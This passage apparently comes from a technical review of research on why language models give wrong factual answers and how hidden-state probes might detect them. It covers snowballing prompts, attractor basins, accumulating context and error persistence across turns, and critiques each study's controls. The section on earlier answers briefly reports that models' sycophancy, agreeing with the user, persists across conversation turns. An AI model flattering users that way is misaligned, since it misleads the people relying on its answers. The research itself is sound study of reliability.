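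The low second figure is unsurprising, since the researchers had selected questions that the model failed six times in a row. The differences between models in errors despite knowledge are more informative. After snowballing prompts, the instruction repaired about half of Mistral's errors, 17–21% of Llama's and only 9–15% of Gemma's. If a model had merely understood the task as giving wrong answers, an explicit request for facts should often have corrected it. This may explain many of Mistral's errors, but most of Gemma's persisted. Even the repairs don't prove that the model understood the request, because any change to the prompt can alter an unstable answer. Adding a sentence with no instruction in it would show how often that happens.

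### A probe for three kinds of answer

To test whether the three kinds of answer differ internally, Simhi and colleagues took up to 1,000 examples of each and trained a linear classifier on 70% of them, using the hidden state at the last token of the answer. On TriviaQA with snowballing prompts, it classified 60–70% of the remaining answers correctly. With the other prompts, accuracy was about 50%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

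All three classes followed the same kind of prompt, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising false demonstrations. It could still have used differences between the questions, since the ones the model lacked the knowledge to answer probably covered more obscure topics.

The comparison between correct answers and errors despite knowledge avoids much of this problem, because the model knows the answer in both cases. In this comparison, a classifier trained on snowballing prompts was only about 5 points less accurate on Alice-and-Bob prompts than one trained on Alice-and-Bob prompts. Simhi and colleagues take this transfer as evidence that artificial prompts can reveal something general about errors despite knowledge.

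The same result is discouraging for detecting surface mimicry. The Alice-and-Bob prompt contains no series of false answers to copy, so the signal the classifier uses in both settings is probably not specific to imitation. The classifier may instead detect that the model knows the fact only weakly, which would make the answer vulnerable to many kinds of prompt.

Models also differ in which questions they get wrong despite knowing the answer. Simhi and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, the number of questions two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For known questions, the similarity between models was about 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For errors despite knowledge, it was only 0.1 to 0.36. If two models each make 100 such errors, a similarity of 0.2 means they share about 33. A detector therefore needs examples from the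 model it will monitor. Classifiers trained on ready-made right and wrong answers were always less accurate than those trained on the model's own.

### Plausible errors and detached ones

Sorting errors by whether the model knows the answer leaves out whether an error draws on something the model has learned about the subject. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between the two. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it may be naming a city that would fit almost anyone. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* calls the first kind of error associated and the second unassociated.

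To sort the errors, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 factual sentences to complete. They then blocked attention from the words that name the subject and measured how much the prediction changed. If $P$ and $Q$ are the predictions before and after, and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M).$$

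The divergence is zero when the predictions are the same and greatest when they share no possible words. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers. In LLaMA, 1,406 errors met this condition and 7,381 did not.

Associated errors resembled correct answers at every stage the researchers examined. The subject's hidden states had about the same length, and attention passed on about as much information from them. At layer 25, the final hidden states of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. For unassociated errors it was about 0.5, as one would expect if the sentence pattern mattered more than the subject. The table gives each detector's AUROC for separating errors from correct answers in LLaMA.

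| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row makes the other results less convincing. Page views contain no information about what happens inside the model, yet they identify unassociated errors almost as well as hidden states do. Of the answers about the least-viewed subjects, 94% were unassociated errors, so a probe could do well by recognising obscure subjects. The labels also make the two groups easier to separate, because the researchers selected unassociated errors for their weak dependence on the subject but did not sort the correct answers in the same way.

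The failure on associated errors is harder to explain away, and it makes refusal training less effective. When LLaMA was trained to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new ones, along with 29.5% of questions it had answered correctly. When it was trained instead on questions that had led to associated errors, it declined only 33% of new ones.

The study did not use false demonstrations or check whether the model could answer correctly under another prompt, so an associated error may come from ignorance or occur despite knowledge. The results still suggest that if false demonstrations led a model to the plausible answer "radium" through Perey's link to the Radium Institute, the hidden state could closely resemble one from correct recall. If the model instead copied "helium" from the prompt, the answer would depend little on Perey and should be easier to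 detect.

A probe that detects crude copying could therefore miss more convincing imitations. Researchers could check this by blocking attention to the subject in snowballing errors. The answers "John F. Kennedy" for a German chancellor and "Mary" for a mother in the Bible may well differ in how much they depend on the question.

### Learned facts as attractor basins

Physicists call a state an attractor if a system moves towards it from many starting points, which together form its basin. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, propose that learned facts act as attractors for a model's hidden states. Different wordings of a question lead to hidden states that settle near the same place, from which the model produces the answer. When the prompt conflicts with a learned fact, it pulls the state away from that fact's basin. If the model has never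 learned the fact, there is no basin for it.

They tested this with facts that they controlled completely. They made up 1,600 identifiers, gave each a random five-digit code and trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to recall the codes, changing only a small set of added weights. For each identifier $i$, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from several wordings to get a centre $m_i$. The margin of a new question $x$ is the distance from its hidden state to the nearest centre:

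$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert.$$

They measured it just before the first digit of the answer. Entropy is in bits.

| Question | Correct | Mean margin | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned code, familiar wording | 100% | 22 | 0.00 |
| Learned code, new wording | 100% | 35 | 0.00 |
| Learned code, a different one in the prompt | 32% | 102 | 0.11 |
| Code never learned | 0% | 133 | 0.38 |

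The margin separated the first row from the last perfectly, while entropy had an AUROC of 0.98. An entropy threshold strict enough to catch every invented code would also reject 99.5% of the correct answers, while a margin threshold that caught them all would reject none. The model was nearly certain of about 13% of the codes it invented.

Conflicts were much harder to diagnose. No measurement at the first digit reached an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether the model would answer correctly. In 96% of conflicts, the nearest centre belonged to the right identifier, but the model still often gave a wrong code. Accuracy fell as the model wrote the code, from about 77% at the first digit to near chance by the fifth, while entropy stayed flat.

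This looks like the difference between error from ignorance and error despite knowledge, but the conflict errors were not imitations. The conflict damaged recall, but the model did not answer with the code in the prompt. Liang and colleagues had trained it with 53 wordings to make the codes robust, and it lost the ability to read a code from the prompt. It copied the code in the prompt 0% of the time, even for an identifier without a learned code.

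Training with a single wording had the opposite effect. In conflicts, the model never gave the learned code and copied the one in the prompt in 40.5% to 99.5% of cases, depending on which weights the researchers had trained. This is closer to mimicry, but the margin no longer separated learned from unlearned codes (AUROC 0.43 to 0.65), even though the model recalled every learned code in the familiar wording. A model can therefore reliably give an answer without a basin that this method can find.

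### Basins for ordinary facts

Liang and colleagues also tested the unmodified model on 196 questions about capitals, official languages and continents, and it answered 149 correctly. The margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.62 for entropy. However, they built the centres only from questions the model had answered correctly, so each correct answer had a centre made from its own question and no wrong answer did.

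Suppose $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are the hidden states for three wordings of one question, and the test uses the first. Its distance to their average is

$$\left\lVert h_1 - \frac{h_1 + h_2 + h_3}{3} \right\rVert = \frac{1}{3} \left\lVert (h_1 - h_2) + (h_1 - h_3) \right\rVert.$$

This is small whenever the three wordings produce similar states, even if the model doesn't know the answer, so perfect separation may show only which questions had a centre.

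Results are weaker for questions without their own centres. With centres from capitals alone, the AUROC was 0.17 for languages and 0.53 for continents. A small network trained on capitals to estimate the margin scored 1.00 on languages, as did entropy, but the network scored only 0.62 on continents. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, centres from the model's correct answers gave an AUROC of 0.86, while centres from capitals gave 0.48.

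Misconceptions are a problem for both the theory and the detector, since a model may have learned a false belief as firmly as a fact. *Hallucination Basins* (2026) found that basins separated more clearly for simple factual questions than for misconceptions, where true and false answers both ended in confident states that overlapped. This fits the finding on associated errors, because both kinds of wrong answer draw on something the model has learned.

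Akarlar (2026) went further in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* and argued that wrong answers have more stable basins than correct ones. He sampled 20 continuations from Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, 27 of which produced at least two correct and two wrong continuations. When completing a sentence about the capital of Myanmar, for example, the model gave Naypyidaw 3 times and Yangon, the former capital, 17 times. Akarlar then copied hidden states between runs of the same prompt. At the most effective layer, copying a state from a wrong run into a correct one made the answer wrong in 87.5% of 24 trials, but copying a state from a correct run into a wrong one corrected the answer in only 33.3%.

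The asymmetry may arise simply because the model usually answers the test prompts incorrectly. When Akarlar resampled them without copying any states, only 10.4% of the answers were correct, so an intervention that merely disturbed a correct run could easily lead to a wrong answer. The control experiments, which used states from other prompts or from other wrong runs, covered only the attempts to repair wrong answers. Without similar controls for spoiling correct answers, the result doesn't show that wrong answers are more stable in general.

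### Misleading context that accumulates

Misleading material can also build up gradually, whereas the basin account treats a conflict as a single event. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA. They ran 16 rounds, adding more text before the question in each round after the first. One series of added text was relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. The other was irrelevant to the question, though the paper describes it as misleading in one place and factual in another.

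After each round, Wei and colleagues measured drift as one minus the cosine similarity between the model's final hidden state and the one from the first round. They also compared the attention weights. Both the drift and the error rate grew, then levelled off after five to seven rounds. They describe this as a point at which attention locks and errors become hard to correct.

Some of the levelling off comes from limits of the measurements. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between attention patterns settled at about 0.69. Its maximum with natural logarithms is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, reached when the two patterns do not overlap at all. The lack of overlap may arise simply because the added text moves the original words to new positions. The error rates also started close to their maximum. With relevant additions, Llama3-8B's rate rose from about 0.90 to 0.94, and with irrelevant ones, Qwen2.5-7B's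 rose from 0.94 after the first addition to 1.00 after the fifth.

The high rates partly reflect a strict definition of error. Wei and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed too much in meaning from the reference answer, mentioned a name or number that the references lacked, or didn't follow from any of them. A true answer could therefore count as wrong because it included an extra name or number. They also didn't check which questions the models could answer under a neutral prompt. The experiment therefore shows that hidden states drift as context accumulates, which any long addition might cause, but it doesn't connect this drift to imitation or to the loss of a known answer.

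### When earlier answers influence later ones

In a conversation, the model's own answers become part of the prompt and could act as demonstrations. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether one wrong answer makes the next answer more likely to be wrong. They generated conversations from factual questions, with similar questions next to each other, and recorded whether each answer was right. They did the same for refusals and for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user.

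They summarised each set of conversations by adding two probabilities, that an error follows an error and that a right answer follows a right answer. This sum is the trace of a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. It can be rewritten as

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{error}) + P(\text{right} \mid \text{right}) = 1 + \big[P(\text{error} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{right})\big].$$

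If earlier answers don't matter, the bracket is zero and the trace is 1. On TriviaQA, the trace averaged 1.12 across three open models, with a 44% chance of an error after an error and 32% after a right answer. The trace was 1.13 on Natural Questions and almost 1.6 for refusals. On the two sets of factual questions, it was 1.02 and 1.14 for GPT-5, and 1.04 and 1.10 for Claude Opus 4.5.

However, similar questions tend to be similarly hard, so errors would cluster even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones. Shuffling the questions largely removed the effect. The researchers interpret this as a sign that persistence needs a coherent topic, but clustering by difficulty would produce the same result.

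In a further test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the same question after different preceding outcomes. The difference between the two error rates was then only about 3 percentage points on both sets of factual questions, compared with an average of 12 to 13 in the main experiment. For sycophancy, the difference was still 13 to 20 points. Conversational history can evidently make some behaviours persist, but it has little effect on factual errors when the question stays the same.

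The hidden states show a similar ranking. For each behaviour, Simhi, Barez and colleagues averaged the states at the first token of the answer, separately for turns with and without the behaviour, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors and 34 to 67 degrees for refusals. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles went with larger traces (rank correlation 0.78). They call this a geometric trap, because the hidden state would have to move further for the model's behaviour to change.

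Much of that correlation comes from differences between kinds of behaviour, because refusals score high on both measures and factual errors score low. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the angles stayed about the same while the traces fell. A wide angle therefore shows that two behaviours have distinct hidden states, but it isn't enough to keep the model in one of them.

### Signals present before the answer

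Many of these differences may exist before the model writes anything. In greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole answer, so one could in principle compute any information in the later hidden states from the prompt's own states. A simple probe may still read that information more easily from the later states. Tracking the hidden states during generation is worthwhile only if it predicts more than a probe of the prompt does.

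Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, trained small neural networks as probes on the prompt hidden states of eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without seeing the response, the probes predicted its length, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They also predicted whether an answer to a medical or science question would be correct, which the paper calls answer confidence. The predictions stayed above chance when the probes were applied to a second dataset for the same task.

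Dong and colleagues interpret this as planning, but predicting whether an answer will be correct may require only information about how hard the question is. When they also applied the networks during the response, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model first outlines its response, then concentrates on the next words and finally returns to the overall goal. But they had trained the networks on prompt states, so the dip may mean that the information takes a different form in the middle of a response, and a network trained on states from there might still find it.

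Simhi and colleagues used snowballing prompts to test whether errors despite knowledge can be detected early. Classifiers trained on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model had answered, could predict these errors. Classifiers trained on states from the end of the answer did worse at this earlier point, reaching 60–70% in some layers on TriviaQA and doing poorly on Natural Questions. The early and late states therefore probably differ in form, and if one classifier is applied throughout, its scores may rise or fall for that reason alone.

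When a model samples its answers, the prompt alone doesn't determine which one it gives. In Akarlar's experiment, the hidden state before the first generated token was the same for right and wrong continuations of a prompt. A probe of that state could predict how often each prompt would lead to an error, with a correlation of 0.78, but not which continuations would contain one. Most of the correlation came from recognising the type of prompt. It was around zero or slightly negative within the set of prompts with invented names and within the set with false premises, while a probe of just the first layer reached 0.62 across all prompts.

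The first sampled token can therefore add information, but often that information is just the answer. Once the model has written "Yangon", a probe that predicts an error may only be responding to that word. To show that the later hidden state contains more information, researchers would have to compare a probe trained on it with one given both the prompt's hidden state and the text written so far.

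The five-digit codes give the best reason to track hidden states throughout generation. When the code in the prompt conflicted with the learned one, Liang and colleagues compared the model's hidden states with those from recalling the learned code and those from reading the code in the prompt. At the first digit, models trained with one wording looked almost the same as models trained with many. By the fourth and fifth digits, the models trained with one wording had moved towards the code in the prompt while the others stayed near the learned one, so a detector that checked only the first digit would have missed the difference.
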